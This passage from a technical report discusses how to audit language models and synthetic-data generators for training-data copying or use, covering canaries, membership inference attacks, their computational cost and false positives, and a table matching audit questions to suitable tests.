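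When many canaries are tested together, they can interfere with one another and make each one harder to detect. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) reduce this interference by choosing canaries that are easy to detect but have little influence on the others. Haney and colleagues also note that some attacks may work over many runs but remain undetectable in a single one.

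Haney and colleagues suggest that an auditor who cannot change the training data can sample records from the training set and a held-out set and treat them as canaries. This works only if the data was originally split between the two sets at random. With this method, the auditor also cannot design records that would expose a suspected weakness.

### Objections and replies

**Computation.** Membership inference can require a great deal of computation for language models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, which serve the same purpose as shadow models, and used 128 in each attack. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and doubling the number of models from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) considers the more usual situation, in which an auditor has one finished model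 and cannot train others. Canaries avoid most of the computation, but the developer must insert them before training, so they cannot help someone who begins to suspect copying after the model's release.

**Dependence on the attacker.** A failed attack may mean that the model is safe or that the attack was weak. Annamalai and colleagues tested one generator with a privacy limit of $\varepsilon=4$. Attacks on its synthetic data gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of 0, while an attack that also used the generator's internal parameters gave 3.10. Haney and colleagues found that no single attack was best for all generators, and that the best distance function varied even among simple distance attacks.

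They recommend running several attacks and treating the result as a minimum level of risk. But reporting only the most successful attack would create false alarms. With 20 independent attacks, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An auditor can avoid this by using half of the canaries to choose the attack and the other half to test it.

*The Canary's Echo* supports the earlier point that a membership attack can succeed even when the synthetic text doesn't copy the training records. In its experiment, each 50-word canary was inserted 16 times into a collection of film reviews, and an attack on the synthetic reviews had an AUC of 0.76. Yet the synthetic text contained on average only 4.9 of an inserted canary's 47 four-word runs, compared with 4.1 for a canary left out of training. Almost no eight-word runs appeared in either case.

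This objection is decisive in a test of whether a model reproduces its training data, but it matters less in a test of whether someone's data affected the model, because small changes in word frequencies are then relevant evidence. An evaluator testing for copying should use a distance as the score, even if another score detects more canaries.

**Unnatural canaries.** Auditors often use strange text as canaries because models memorise it well. *The Canary's Echo* found that such canaries can work poorly for auditing synthetic text. An attack with access to the model's probabilities detected them almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.996 or higher. But the model rarely wrote anything similar when asked for an ordinary review or news item, and attacks based on similarity to the synthetic text had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56. These attacks averaged over the 25 most similar texts, so a single exact copy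 would have contributed only 1/25 of the score, and the results are not a fair test of distance to the single nearest output.

One remedy is to begin each canary with ordinary text and end it with something surprising. The ordinary beginning makes the model more likely to begin its output in a similar way, and the surprising ending is easier to detect. For film reviews, this raised the AUC of the best attack on synthetic text to 0.76, compared with 0.67 for fully artificial canaries and 0.74 for natural ones. The improvement over natural canaries is small, and ordinary records seldom occur 16 times.

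Training conditions also affect memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models trained with and without randomly inserted passages, biographies and test questions. When the training set was smaller, its models were better at memorising a password that appeared only once. They could also forget inserted text that did not appear again. A canary test could therefore exaggerate how much the final model retains of its ordinary data if it uses a small trial model or inserts canaries only near the end of training.

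### Matching the question to the test

Training on a record, being influenced by it and copying it are different things. A model may train on a record and retain no detectable trace of it, so finding no influence does not prove that the developer left the record out.

| Question | Suitable test | Data needed | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this record copied? | Distance from the record to the nearest output, compared with the same distance for similar unseen records | The record, many outputs (prompted with part of the record if possible) and well-matched unseen records | The test can miss rare or heavily altered copies, and a near-duplicate may be the real source |
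| Did this record influence the model? | Comparison of models trained with and without the record, using shadow models if necessary | The training method, similar data and enough computing power for many runs | Small effects can go undetected, and the result describes the training method better than one finished model |
| Was this record used, if it contains a random marker? | Rank of the true marker among the alternatives that could have been chosen | The list of alternatives and access to the model's probabilities or outputs | The false-positive rate is known, but a model can train on the marker without retaining it |
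| Was this record used, if it contains no marker? | Extraction of a long, unpredictable passage, or membership inference with a random held-out set | The record and either a way to prompt the model or held-out records from the original split | Near-duplicates can mislead the first test, the second is often weak, and neither can prove that the record was not used |
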